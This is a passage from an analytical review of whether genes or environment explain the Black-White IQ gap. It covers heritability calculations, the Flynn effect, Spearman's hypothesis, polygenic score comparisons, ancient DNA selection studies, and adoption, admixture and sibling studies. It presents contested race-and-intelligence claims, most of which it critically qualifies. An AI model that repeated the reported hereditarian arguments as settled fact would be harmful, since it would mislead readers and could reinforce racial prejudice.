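On a scale with an SD of 15, the environmental SD is 15 × √(1 − heritability). At a heritability of 0.75 it is 7.5 points, so for environment alone to explain a 15-point gap, the two groups' average environments would have to be 2.0 environmental SDs apart. At 0.4 it is 11.6 points, and they would have to be 1.3 apart. Jensen favoured a heritability of about 0.8, but Turkheimer points out in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that DNA-based estimates are almost always much lower. The table shows where the average Black environment would have to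 rank among white environments, ordered by their effect on IQ. It includes the 12-point gap found in the 2014 Wechsler sample.

| Heritability | Environmental SDs for 15 points | Position among white environments | Environmental SDs for 12 points | Position among white environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 2nd percentile | 1.6 | 5th percentile |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 6th percentile | 1.3 | 10th percentile |
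| 0.4 | 1.3 | 10th percentile | 1.0 | 15th percentile |

In *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray used a heritability of 0.6 for IQ. At that value, environment alone could explain the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans only if the average Black American's environment were at the 6th percentile of white Americans' environments. They found this implausible because fewer than 94% of white Americans have higher incomes or better schools than the average Black American. With a heritability of 0.4 and a gap of 12 points, the required difference in environments no longer looks implausible.

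The calculation assumes that the heritability estimate is right for both groups, that genetic and environmental effects add up, and that the two are uncorrelated. It also counts everything non-genetic as environment, including random error in the test. Random error can't create a gap between groups, so including it makes an environmental explanation look more plausible than it should. If a tenth of the variation in scores is error, the environmental difference needed to explain the gap at a heritability of 0.75 rises from 2.0 SDs to about 2.6.

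Rushton and Jensen add that the causes environmentalists usually propose, such as social class and parenting, are ones that siblings share. In the twin data they cite, the shared environment accounts for about 30% of the variation in IQ up to age 20 and almost none in adulthood. That is a real problem for explanations based on ordinary differences between families. However, Block notes that adoption agencies avoid the poorest homes, so adoption studies leave those homes out. And a condition that everybody in a group shares doesn't show up as variation within the group.

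Jensen called such a condition a "Factor X", which lowers one group's scores but explains no differences among its members. Hereditarians think none exists. Rushton and Jensen cite work by David Rowe and colleagues, who compared the correlations among home background, friends, school achievement and delinquency in 8,528 white and 3,392 Black young people. The correlations were as similar between the two groups as between random halves of one group.

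This is evidence against causes that affect some Black children much more than others, because such causes would probably disturb the correlations. It can't rule out a cause that affects them all about equally, since subtracting ten points from everyone's score leaves every correlation unchanged. But it is doubtful that any real disadvantage is that uniform, since discrimination, for example, varies a lot from person to person.

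Lewontin also warns against judging environments only by what researchers happen to measure. In his example, a chemist finds too little nitrate in the soil of the stunted corn and corrects it. The plants improve only partly, and the researchers conclude that the rest of the difference is genetic. But the soil also lacks the trace of zinc that the plants need, which nobody thought to test for. Similarly, income and school quality may be only part of the environmental difference between groups. However, people can invoke an unknown cause to defend any theory, so this possibility is more a reason to withhold judgement than to believe an environmental explanation.

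### The Flynn effect

Two groups can differ by more than 15 IQ points for reasons that aren't genetic, even when IQ is highly heritable within each group. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a rise known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. The Dutch gain was among the largest. The Netherlands gave military conscripts the same test of abstract reasoning for decades, and according to Block, the average for 18-year-olds rose by 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. The gene pool can't have changed enough in thirty years to explain that rise.

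At a heritability of 0.75, a gain of 21 points requires a shift of 2.8 environmental SDs. Flynn applied Herrnstein and Murray's method and found that 99% of the 1982 conscripts must have had a better environment for IQ than the average conscript of 1952. By their standard in *The Bell Curve*, such a shift is even less plausible than an environmental explanation of the Black-White gap, yet it happened. The size of the required difference therefore can't rule out an environmental cause. Johnson, a biologist at the University of California, Davis, adds that gaps as large as the American one often occur between populations of the same race.

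None of this identifies the cause of the Black-White gap. The Dutch cohorts lived thirty years apart, whereas Black and white Americans of the same age live in the same country at the same time and share much of its popular culture. A hereditarian can accept that modernisation raised everyone's scores and still doubt that the two groups' environments differ as much as the Dutch environments of 1952 and 1982 did.

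In 2001, William Dickens and Flynn proposed a model to explain how small environmental differences could have such large effects. In their model, ability and environment reinforce each other. A child who finds reading easy reads more, gets into a better class and improves further. If genes supplied the initial advantage, all of that improvement counts as genetic. The effect of a brief advantage, such as one good teacher, soon fades, but a lasting environmental advantage can build up just as a genetic one does.

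Suppose each point of disadvantage worsens a child's environment enough to add another two-thirds of a point. A lasting 5-point handicap then grows to 5 + 3.3 + 2.2 + ... = 15 points. If the ordinary environmental SD is 7.5 points, the initial handicap was only two-thirds of an SD, not the 2.0 SDs in the simple calculation. Dickens and Flynn also included a social multiplier. When many people improve, each has more capable classmates and colleagues to learn from.

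The model shows how heritability can be high even when environmental effects are large. But its multipliers are hard to measure, and David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers objected in 2002 that this kind of feedback should also have widened the spread of scores as the average rose. The model also doesn't establish what caused the gap between groups, because it would amplify a small genetic difference in the same way as a small environmental one.

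### Spearman's hypothesis

Russell Warne, a psychologist who co-wrote the reply to Schraiber and Edge, argued in 2021 that genes cause at least part of the average differences between American racial groups. Part of his case concerns the pattern of scores across tests. A test's *g loading* is its correlation with the general factor *g*. *Spearman's hypothesis*, which Jensen named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, is the claim that the Black-White gap is larger on tests with higher *g* loadings.

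Jensen tested this by correlating each test's *g* loading with the gap on that test, measured in standard deviations. Rushton and Jensen report a correlation of 0.62 across 17 datasets. *The Reversal of Spearman's Hypothesis in Incarcerated Populations* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2025) cites a later meta-analysis of adult studies that found 0.57.

The pattern is less consistent within a single battery. Woodley of Menie and colleagues list ten subtests of the Wechsler adult test for three age groups. General knowledge has a *g* loading of 0.89 and a gap of about 0.8 SD, while repeating strings of digits has a loading of 0.63 and a gap of about 0.5 SD, as the hypothesis predicts. But the largest gap, about one SD, is on copying patterns with blocks, which has a loading of only 0.72. The correlations between loading and gap for the three age groups are 0.30, 0.48 and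 0.33, and with ten subtests none is statistically significant.

If Spearman's hypothesis is true, the gap mostly concerns general ability and does not come from a few oddly chosen questions. That would not establish the cause, because anything that harms general ability, whether a gene, lead exposure or years of bad schooling, should produce larger gaps on the tests that measure general ability best.

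Hereditarians therefore also argue from how the gap varies across tests. Rushton and Jensen report that the gap is also larger on tests that are more heritable, with a correlation of 0.67 in one study of 13 tests. By contrast, score gains from adoption, the Head Start preschool programme and the Flynn effect tend to be larger on tests with lower *g* loadings. Known environmental influences thus seem to produce a different pattern from the Black-White gap.

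This is suggestive, but there are two problems. First, the Black gains that Dickens and Flynn measured between 1972 and 2002 were nearly as large on *g* as on IQ as a whole, and those gains were almost certainly environmental. Second, tests with high *g* loadings also tend to depend more on culture. In the Wechsler data, *g* loading correlates at 0.87 with a measure of dependence on culture. Kees-Jan Kan argued in 2011 that this accounts for much of Spearman's hypothesis. The block test is also a problem for Kan's argument, because it hardly depends on culture but still shows the largest gap.

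Woodley of Menie and colleagues also describe four datasets from prisons and similar institutions. In three of them the correlation was zero or negative, which they attribute to harsh conditions that differed by race. The samples are old and few, but they suggest the pattern can depend on where people live.

### Do the tests measure the same thing in both groups?

Warne's other argument concerns *measurement invariance*, which a test has if people with the same underlying ability have the same expected score on each part of it, regardless of group. Vocabulary tests often lack it. Rushton and Jensen accept that English vocabulary items are biased against people who grew up speaking another language, and estimate that this bias accounts for about half an SD of a two-SD gap between Black and white South Africans.

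Researchers check invariance in three stages. They test whether the test's parts cluster into the same abilities in both groups, then whether each part depends on those abilities equally strongly, and finally whether people of equal ability get equal scores on each part. The last stage matters most for comparing averages, because a part could track ability well within both groups and still be harder for everyone in one of them. Much of the evidence that Rushton and Jensen cite, including a comparison of 269,968 US Air Force officer applicants, shows only that the same abilities appear in each group. Conor Dolan and colleagues applied stricter tests to two American datasets around 2000, and invariance held fairly well. Dolan also found that the data could barely distinguish a gap in *g* from a gap in several narrower abilities.

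Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that a common defense of the tests, that they predict grades and job performance about equally well for Black and white Americans, is weaker than it seems. An unbiased test still contains random error, so among people with the same score, those from a lower-scoring group will on average have slightly lower true ability. A single prediction formula for everyone should therefore slightly overpredict that group's later performance. If the formula predicts equally well for both groups, the test itself probably has some bias.

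If invariance holds, the gap in scores reflects a gap in the abilities that the test measures, and explanations based on unfair questions fail. Warne goes further and concludes that the gap must have the same causes as differences within each group. This has some merit, because a cause that affected only one group would have to lower scores on each part of the test in proportion to how much that part depends on ability. Unfamiliar words or anxiety about certain questions would be unlikely to do that, but a cause that lowers the ability itself would. Similarly, two accurate rulers would agree on the height of every plant in both of Lewontin's plots, but their measurements wouldn't show which plot had the poor soil.

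The Flynn effect gives hereditarians some support. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared older and newer generations on five sets of tests and found that measurement invariance failed, so part of the rise reflects changes in how people handle particular tests rather than a general gain in ability. The gains among Dutch conscripts are therefore an imperfect model for the Black-White gap, but they still show that scores can rise by more than 15 points without any genetic change.

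## Can genetic scores be compared across populations?

Heritability gives neither the size nor the direction of a genetic difference between two groups. In principle, researchers could find both by identifying the variants that affect a trait and comparing how common they are in each group. Researchers try to do this by comparing average *polygenic scores*.

A polygenic score adds up a person's trait-associated variants, weighted by their estimated effects. Suppose each copy of one variant is estimated to add 0.02 SD of schooling, and each copy of another to subtract 0.01 SD. Someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.03 SD from those variants. The estimates come from a GWAS of one set of people, called the *discovery sample*. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) identified 3,952 variants associated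 with schooling in a discovery sample of 3,037,499 people.

Since everyone carries two copies of most variants, the difference between two populations' average scores is:

difference in average score = 2 × the sum, over all variants, of (estimated effect × difference in frequency)

A difference in polygenic scores between two populations shows a genetic difference in the trait only if, in both populations, the variants have the effects estimated in the GWAS, and the score doesn't omit variants that would change the result. Even then, environmental differences may add to the genetic difference or outweigh it, as Rosenberg, Edge and colleagues (2018) point out in *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*.

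### The height of northern and southern Europeans

Population stratification is the main reason an estimated effect may not be real. Suppose northern Europeans in a GWAS are slightly taller because they ate better as children. Every variant that is more common in the north will then seem to raise height a little. If the false effect is 0.001 SD per copy, nobody will notice it for any single variant, because the standard error is nearly 0.003 even with 250,000 people. But if 1,000 such variants enter the score, each five percentage points more common in the north, northerners will score 2 × 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.1 SD higher even if there is no genetic difference in height.

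Blanc and Berg (2024) explain in *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* that the standard corrections for ancestry work well for their original purpose of avoiding identifying the wrong variants. However, the slight biases that remain matter much more when researchers add up thousands of estimates.

Something like this happened with height. During the 2010s, several research groups reported that height-raising variants were more common in northern than in southern Europe, by more than chance would produce, and attributed the difference to natural selection. According to the review *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics*, most of these groups relied on effect estimates from a consortium that had pooled 79 studies. UK Biobank later provided a large sample from one country.

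Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) found in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* that the signal was much weaker or absent with estimates from that sample. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) reached much the same conclusion in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, though they still found a small signal of selection within Britain. Howe and colleagues used sibling data, which stratification can't distort, and reported strong evidence that selection has favoured taller people over the past 2,000 years. However, the correlation between variants' links to height and signs of recent selection was small, at 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020). Selection on height may well be real, but the north–south difference was largely an artefact.

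Scores for schooling and IQ are more vulnerable to this problem than scores for height. *No, intelligence is not like height* (Gusev, 2024) cites work comparing genetic effects estimated across a population with direct effects estimated within families. The squared genetic correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, was 0.96 for height, 0.55 for schooling and 0.24 for IQ.

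In *A reply to Harden*, Coop and Przeworski (2022) object to treating polygenic scores in general as the outcome of a lottery, comparable to a randomised trial. Siblings inherit their parents' variants at random, but people were not randomly assigned to populations.

### Why scores predict less well in other populations

A score can also fail because its variants are only markers. A GWAS rarely identifies the variant that affects the trait, and usually finds a nearby one that people tend to inherit with it. Geneticists call this correlation *linkage disequilibrium*. If a marker accompanies the causal variant 95% of the time in Europeans but only 60% of the time in another population, the effect estimated in Europeans will be wrong in the other population. Correlated stretches of DNA are generally shorter in African populations, so markers found in Europeans are less reliable in them.

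The discovery sample also determines which variants a score can include. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi and Harpak, 2020) reports that about 80% of people in GWAS have European ancestry, and *Lottery, luck, or legacy* adds that participants are wealthier than average. A variant that is rare in Europe but common elsewhere may be missing from the score, or the estimate of its effect may be very uncertain. For example, one variant found in people with Native American ancestry lowers height by about 2.2 cm, and a European study would miss it.

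The loss of accuracy is large. Mostafavi and Harpak cite a score for schooling that accounted for 10.6% of the variation among European Americans but 1.6% among African Americans. A score for height accounted for about 11% in Britain and 3% in Japan. Confounding within families doesn't seem to be the main reason. Aporia's *Why don’t polygenic scores work well in all groups?* describes a study in which scores from European siblings worked just as poorly in people of African ancestry as scores from unrelated Europeans.

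Poor accuracy doesn't by itself bias a score for or against a population. Piffer, whose work on national IQs appears below, argues that the variants missing from a score will include some that raise the trait and some that lower it, so their effects should tend to cancel. That is reasonable on average over many comparisons, but in a single comparison, such as Europeans with West Africans, the errors needn't cancel, and nobody can tell from the score which population they favor. *The Bell Curve Revisited*, which used polygenic scores to test several of Herrnstein and Murray's claims, left out their claims about race because the method could not give unbiased comparisons across continental ancestries.

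Drawing the discovery sample from outside the populations being compared can reduce bias from stratification. If researchers use effects estimated in East Asians to compare northern and southern Europeans, differences in diet or schooling between the two European groups can't distort the result. But Blanc and Berg point out that these scores are less accurate, so they may miss a real difference.

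### Effects that change with the environment

Even a correctly identified variant may not have the same effect everywhere. For example, a variant that makes children more willing to sit still may lead to much more schooling where teachers expel restless pupils, but very little more where they don't.

Mostafavi and Harpak looked for such effects within a single ancestry group, 337,536 participants whom UK Biobank classed as white British. They divided the participants into quarters by neighbourhood deprivation and used a score to predict years of schooling in each. The score was twice as accurate in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. When the discovery sample came only from the most deprived quarter, accuracy in the least deprived quarter was less than half as high. This drop is about as large as the average loss when researchers apply European scores to East Asians, even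 though these participants had almost the same ancestry.

Mostafavi and Harpak couldn't determine the cause. It might include parents' indirect effects, assortative mating, and genetic effects that differ between environments. Whatever the cause, the weights in a score for schooling partly reflect the conditions in which the discovery sample lived. Black and white Americans differ far more in those conditions than in the ones that affect blood type.

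### Piffer's comparison and Bird's test

Some hereditarians have compared scores across populations despite these problems. *Evidence for Recent Polygenic Selection on Educational Attainment and Intelligence* (Piffer, 2019) used 2,411 variants associated with schooling to calculate average genetic scores for 26 populations in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of DNA from around the world. Across the 23 populations with an estimated average IQ, these scores and the IQ estimates correlated at 0.89. East Asian populations generally had the highest genetic scores, followed by European populations, and African populations had the lowest.

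Related populations resemble each other, so a strong correlation could arise by accident. Piffer checked this with 943 scores built from random variants. Their average correlation with IQ was 0.33, and none correlated as strongly as the real score. Piffer also reported that pairs of populations that differed more in the score differed more in IQ, after adjusting for their overall genetic distance.

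These checks address chance but not stratification. Random variants with randomly assigned effects don't contain the bias that a GWAS can introduce, so they can't show how much of the real score's correlation comes from that bias. The IQ estimates are another weakness. Piffer's values for African populations range from 62 to 74, well below the average of about 82 that Wicherts and colleagues found.

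Piffer's own data also suggest that the score is a poor guide to the causes of gaps. People in Spain and Colombia had scores of 0.22 and 0.23, but estimated IQs of 97 and 83.5. Gambians and Barbadians both scored −1.30, but had estimated IQs of 62 and 83. When Piffer applied the method to height, the correlation between scores and average height was only 0.49, even though height scores predict individuals' height much better than schooling scores predict their schooling. So a high correlation across populations isn't a reliable sign that a score is valid.

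Bird (2021), in *No support for the hereditarian hypothesis of the Black–White achievement gap*, tested whether natural selection had made Europeans and Africans differ in these variants. Of 1,271 variants associated with schooling, 685 had data for all five European and five African populations compared. Bird multiplied each variant's difference in frequency by its estimated effect and added the results. Bird then repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the directions of the effects assigned at random, to see what *genetic drift*, the random change in variant frequencies over generations, would produce.

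The difference between Europeans and Africans was larger than drift would explain when Bird used effect estimates from the general population. With estimates from siblings, it was much smaller, and drift could easily explain it. Bird also compared the variants' F_ST, which measures how far populations differ in variant frequencies, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no shared variants). The schooling variants had an F_ST of 0.111, slightly below the benchmark of 0.118, so they were no more differentiated than one would expect without selection.

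Frost (2021), in *The mismeasure of genetic differentiation*, replied that the sibling estimates came from only about 20,000 pairs, compared with more than a million people for the population estimates, so noise could hide a real difference. This objection is sound, and Bird had acknowledged that larger datasets might give a different result. We would expect a weaker signal in siblings if stratification had created the original difference, but also if the difference were real and the sibling sample too small.

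Frost also said that an F_ST of 0.111 counts as moderate differentiation on a widely used scale. That is beside the point, because the comparison was meant to test whether these variants differ more than others do. But the F_ST test is still weak because it ignores direction. Variants that all shifted slightly in favour of one population could still have an ordinary F_ST.

Frost asked how the circumstances of Black Americans could distort effects estimated only in Europeans. The distortion can come from differences within Europe instead. Blanc and Berg show that bias arises when ancestry in the sample used to estimate the effects varies along some of the same lines as ancestry in the populations being compared. If some variants differ in frequency both between southern and northern Europe and between Africa and Europe, a difference in schooling within Europe can produce a false difference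 in scores between the continents.

A larger sibling study would reduce the noise but wouldn't remove every problem. Bird noted that researchers had chosen the variants using population data, so their selection probably still reflected some confounding. Veller adds in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* (2024) that a score can still be biased even when the family estimates for single variants are unbiased, because each family provides information about a different set of variants.

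### Ancient DNA

Ancient DNA lets researchers track how variant frequencies changed over time. Piffer and Kirkegaard (2024) reported in *Evolutionary Trends of Polygenic Scores in European Populations* that genetic scores for schooling and IQ had risen in Europe over the past 12,000 years. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, a far larger study with much stricter controls. They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern people.

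Migration makes such data hard to interpret. When farmers or herders replaced earlier inhabitants, thousands of variants changed in frequency without any selection for a trait. Akbari and colleagues therefore used each person's genetic similarity to all the others to predict which variants that person would carry, then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. For height, an uncorrected analysis showed an overwhelmingly significant trend, which disappeared after this correction.

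The genetic score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by 0.74 SD over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 SD and the score for household income by 1.12 SD. Most of the change happened more than about 2,000 years ago. It was spread over many variants, since the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before these signals stopped being significant.

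These are SDs of the scores, not of the traits. If a score accounted for 10% of the variation in test results, a 0.74 SD rise in the score would predict a rise of about 0.23 SD in the results, or 3.5 IQ points. The full genetic change could be larger, because the score includes only some of the relevant variants, or smaller, if its weights don't hold for people who lived thousands of years ago.

Akbari and colleagues ran two further checks on whether stratification had created the trend, using schooling because it had the largest samples. They first recalculated the score with effects estimated in East Asians, whose population structure is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and the rise was still clearly significant. When they used estimates from family studies, the evidence was much weaker, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.029 on three tests that usually give similar results. The East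 Asian result makes it hard to dismiss the trend as an artefact of European stratification, so the trend is considerably better evidence than a comparison of scores between living populations.

It is much less clear what selection was acting on. Akbari and colleagues point out that schooling, household income and intelligence tests did not exist in the preliterate societies where most of the change occurred. The variants linked to schooling overlap heavily with variants that lower body fat and other risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. The researchers couldn't separate cognitive from non-cognitive influences on schooling, and they found no trend for brain volume. Selection can also change direction, and in Iceland it has lowered the score for schooling over the past century.

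Hereditarians have used such trends to argue about living populations. In *Facing the facts about test score gaps*, Conner argues from seven lines of evidence that genes cause part of the Black-White gap. Aporia, the magazine that published the essay, lists the rise in European scores as the seventh in a summary on its website. The argument is that evolution on other continents is unlikely to have had exactly the same effect on average intelligence.

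Exact equality is unlikely, but that doesn't show which population would have the advantage. If the score rose by 0.74 SD in West Eurasia, it might have risen by 0.4 SD in West Africa over the same period, or by 1 SD. Populations could also have started from different levels ten thousand years ago. Akbari and colleagues have no comparable series from Africa or East Asia, and say it would be interesting to apply their approach to other regions. Their East Asian check doesn't provide such a series, because it applied East Asian effect estimates to West Eurasian genomes.

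### How large a difference could arise by chance?

Genetic drift can make populations differ in a trait even without selection, and the expected size of the difference doesn't depend on how many genetic variants affect the trait. Each additional variant gives two populations another chance to move apart, just as the gap between the number of heads and tails tends to grow with more coin tosses, even though the share of heads gets closer to half. But each variant also has a smaller effect when more are involved, and the two tendencies cancel. In *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), Lala and Feldman are therefore mistaken to argue that drift is an implausible cause of IQ differences because thousands of random changes would have to favour the same population.

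The size does depend on heritability and on F_ST. Fuerst (2025), in *Misestimation of Expected Genetic Differences*, uses an F_ST of 0.12 between Europeans and Africans and calculates that drift would typically produce a difference of 0.62 SD if heritability is 0.35, and 0.74 SD if it is 0.5. These figures seem about 40% too high, because Fuerst treats the variance that drift produces among many populations as if it were the variance between two. For two populations, the standard theory gives:

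typical genetic difference in SDs = 2 × √(F_ST × heritability / (1 − F_ST))

This comes to 0.44 SD at a heritability of 0.35 and 0.52 SD at 0.5. Gusev calls the expected difference in schooling "minuscule" because only 0.6% of the variation would be between populations, given a heritability of 0.04 (from common variants within families) and an F_ST of 0.15. But 0.6% still corresponds to a difference of about 0.15 SD, and a figure based only on common variants is probably too low.

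Drift is equally likely to put either population ahead. If heritability is 0.5, drift would put one particular population at least 0.8 SD behind the other about 6% of the time. If heritability is 0.14, the within-family estimate for cognitive ability from common variants, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. Fuerst acknowledges that real differences may be smaller than drift predicts, for example if selection favoured similar levels of a trait everywhere. Fuerst also notes that personality differs little between ancestry groups living in the same country.

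Polygenic scores provide no good evidence that the genetic difference in test scores between two populations favours the higher-scoring group or contributes to any present gap, but there is also no good reason to assume that the difference is exactly zero. Larger samples from Africa would make polygenic scores more accurate there, but they wouldn't separate the effects of ancestry from those of the conditions that go with it. Comparing siblings in populations of mixed ancestry is a better test, because siblings grow up in the same home but inherit slightly different proportions of each ancestry by chance. Researchers have begun to use this test in Mexico City.

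## What do studies of adoption and mixed ancestry show?

In most families, ancestry and upbringing go together. To separate them, researchers have studied exceptions, such as Black children with white adoptive parents, or siblings who by chance inherited slightly different amounts of African ancestry. If genes cause much of the Black-white gap in test scores, children with more African ancestry should tend to score lower even when they grow up in similar homes.

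### German children of occupation soldiers

After the Second World War, thousands of German women had children with soldiers of the occupying armies. The psychologist Klaus Eyferth gave a German version of the Wechsler test to some of these children, all raised by their white German mothers, and published the results in 1961. Children with Black fathers had an average IQ of 96.5, compared with 97.2 for a group of 83 children with white fathers.

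Rushton and Jensen argue that genes account for about 80% of the American gap, or 12 points of a 15-point gap. If they were right, children with one Black parent should inherit half of that disadvantage, or 6 points. Eyferth found a difference of 0.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly four points either way.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how the fathers would have scored. Rushton and Jensen object that the US Army's entrance test rejected about 30% of Black recruits and only 3% of white ones, so the Black soldiers were a more selected group. They add that 20 to 25% of the fathers counted as Black were French North Africans. James Flynn, who reanalysed the study in 1980, estimated that the army's selection had removed only a minor part of the gap between Black and white men. But if the North African fathers passed on no disadvantage, the predicted difference falls from 6 points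 to about 4.7, and even slight selection would bring it within the margin of error.

Another problem is that boys in the comparison group averaged 101 and girls 93, a difference with no obvious explanation. Most of the children were also under 13, when genes account for less of the variation in IQ than they do later. Eyferth's results count against the view that genes explain most of the gap, but they can't exclude a smaller genetic contribution.

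### The Minnesota adoption study

Sandra Scarr and Richard Weinberg tested children in well-off white families in Minnesota, including 130 adopted children with one or two Black birth parents. At about age 7, these 130 scored above the average for white Americans. When Scarr and Weinberg published this in 1976, it looked like strong support for an environmental explanation. With Irwin Waldman, they tested the children again at about 17 and published the results in 1992.

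The second round mostly used newer editions of the tests, which give lower scores for the same performance. The table shows the scores that John Loehlin published in 2000, after correcting for this.

| Child's birth parents | Children | IQ at age 7 | IQ at age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both white, not adopted | 101 | 110.5 | 105.5 |
| Both white | 16 | 111.5 | 101.5 |
| One Black, one white | 55 | 105.4 | 93.2 |
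| Asian or Indigenous American | 12 | 96.1 | 91.2 |
| Both Black | 21 | 91.4 | 83.7 |

Michael Levin and Richard Lynn argued in separate papers in 1994 that these results support a genetic explanation. At 17, adoptees with two Black parents scored 17.8 points below white adoptees, despite growing up in similar homes. Adoptees with one Black parent scored in between.

Waldman, Weinberg and Scarr replied that the groups had different backgrounds before adoption. Children with two Black birth parents were older when adopted and had moved between more temporary homes, and their birth parents had about a year less schooling than those of the mixed children. Waldman and colleagues also pointed out that Levin and Lynn had left out the Asian and Indigenous American adoptees, whose low scores fit an explanation based on early placement.

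This explanation also has a problem, because the gap between the Black and white adoptees barely shrank between ages 7 and 17. Over the same period, the share of IQ variation associated with the children's circumstances before adoption fell from 32% to 13%, as one would expect if the effects of early hardship wear off.

But that gap is based on 16 white adoptees and 21 Black ones, so its margin of error is about ten points either way. White adoptees with low scores were also more likely to drop out of the study. Drew Thomas corrected for this in 2016 and estimated that the gap at age 17 was 11.7 points for adoptees with two Black parents and 3.5 points for those with one.

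Nearly all of the mixed children also had white birth mothers, unlike the Black children. Lee Willerman and colleagues had found in 1974 that mixed children with white mothers scored about nine points higher at age 4 than mixed children with Black mothers. Both groups had one Black and one white parent, so genetic differences between races can't easily explain the gap. The home may have caused it in Willerman's families, but Loehlin noted that the cause could also have been conditions during pregnancy, which adoption doesn't equalise.

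Adoption also doesn't change how teachers and strangers treat a child who looks Black. The Minnesota data allow one small test of whether adoptive parents' expectations affect scores. Twelve mixed children whose adoptive parents wrongly believed that both birth parents were Black scored about the same as the other mixed children. With only twelve children, though, a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed.

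Scarr wrote in 1998 that the Black adoptees had performed no better than Black children raised by their own families in the same area. Scarr concluded that the results could support either a genetic or an environmental explanation, which still seems right, and that the team should have been agnostic from the start.

In 1986, Elsie Moore compared 46 adopted Black and mixed-race children aged 7 to 10, half of them raised in Black middle-class families and half in white ones. The children in white families had an average IQ of 117, and those in Black families averaged 104. Moore attributed the difference to how the two sets of parents brought up young children. This suggests that some of the difference between the groups is cultural, even among families of similar social class. But the samples were small, and nobody retested the children as teenagers. The mixed-race children in Minnesota lost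 12 points between ages 7 and 17, so the advantage Moore found may not have lasted either.

### Comparing people by their share of African ancestry

Black Americans vary a good deal in how much European ancestry they have. If genes explain part of the gap, those with more European ancestry should score higher on average. In 1977 Scarr and colleagues tested this on 362 Black children in Philadelphia, all twins. They estimated each child's ancestry from blood groups and blood proteins, and found practically no relationship between ancestry and test scores.

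The study could hardly have distinguished a large genetic effect from none. Suppose genes caused a 12-point difference, and the children's African ancestry had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which is about typical. Ancestry would correlate with IQ at only about 0.12, even if the researchers could measure it perfectly. Blood groups are a poor measure of ancestry, which would lower the correlation further, and with 362 children the margin of error was at least 0.1 either way.

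DNA gives much better estimates of ancestry, and larger studies using it do find a relationship between ancestry and test scores. Their method, *admixture regression*, fits a line relating people's scores to their share of each ancestry. Shibaev and Fuerst (2026), in *Admixture Regression, Cognitive Ability, and Educational Attainment*, applied it to a national survey that has followed American teenagers since the 1990s. Among 1,921 people in the African-ancestry sample, ten percentage points more African ancestry was associated with a general ability score about 0.14 SD lower, or about two IQ points. Extending the line from 0% to 100% African ancestry gives a difference of 1.36 SD.

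Nobody in the sample had less than 55% African ancestry, so much of that line is extrapolation. The result for Indigenous American ancestry was larger, at 1.75 SD, but is less trustworthy. Ancestry among the 813 people in the Hispanic sample ranged only from 8 to 50%, and Shibaev and Fuerst found that the tests didn't measure the same ability at different levels of ancestry.

The more serious problem is that ancestry also reflects family history. In *Ancestry and Education*, Turkheimer gives the example of a child whose mother was enslaved and whose father was the enslaver. Along with the father's genes, the child might inherit some of the advantages of a privileged parent. The child's descendants could then have both more European ancestry and more property or schooling. People with more European ancestry also tend to have lighter skin, which can affect how others treat them.

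Shibaev and Fuerst tried to account for this by adjusting for parents' education and income and for interviewer-rated skin colour. The associations with ancestry became weaker but remained. Kirkegaard's *Genomic ancestry, cognitive ability and parental social status* reports the same pattern in about 1,500 children and concludes that most non-genetic explanations are incompatible with it.

That conclusion is too strong. A single year's income is a poor measure of a family's wealth or how the grandparents lived, and a five-point rating of skin colour is crude, so adjusting for them leaves much of the confounding. (Adjusting for parents' education can also remove part of any genetic effect, since genes may have affected how much education the parents got.) Shibaev and Fuerst are more careful, acknowledging that simple regressions can't distinguish the effects of genes from those of culture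 that parents pass on to their children.

A policy that treats every Black person alike, such as a ban on voting, can't by itself explain why Black people with more European ancestry score higher than those with less. This is a reasonable objection to some environmental explanations, but disadvantages that families inherit and discrimination based on how dark someone's skin is could both produce that pattern.

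### Siblings in Mexico City

Siblings share parents, grandparents and usually a home, so comparing them controls for most of this family history. Their ancestry still differs slightly because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of each stretch of DNA a child receives. If one copy came from an Indigenous ancestor and the other from a Spanish one, a brother may inherit the first and his sister the second. Across the whole genome, one sibling may have 66% Indigenous American ancestry and the other 69%.

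Wang, Berumen and colleagues (2026), in *Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population*, used these small differences in the largest study of its kind. Their data came from adults aged 35 or older in two districts of Mexico City who joined a health study between 1998 and 2004. On average, participants had 67% Indigenous American, 29% European and 4% African ancestry. Wang and colleagues first measured the association between ancestry and each of 15 traits among 52,583 unrelated people. They then analysed 39,714 people from 17,627 families, nearly all of them sibling groups, to see whether the associations held within families.

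The table gives results for three traits, comparing Indigenous American ancestry with European ancestry. For height and schooling, each number is the estimated difference between 0% and 100% Indigenous ancestry. For diabetes, it is the change in the odds for each additional ten percentage points of Indigenous ancestry.

| Trait | Among unrelated people | Within families |
|---|---|---|
| Height | −1.98 SD | −1.51 SD (95% confidence interval −2.03 to −1.00) |
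| Type 2 diabetes | odds 19% higher | odds 67% higher (28 to 118%) |
| Schooling | −2.03 SD | close to zero, not significant |

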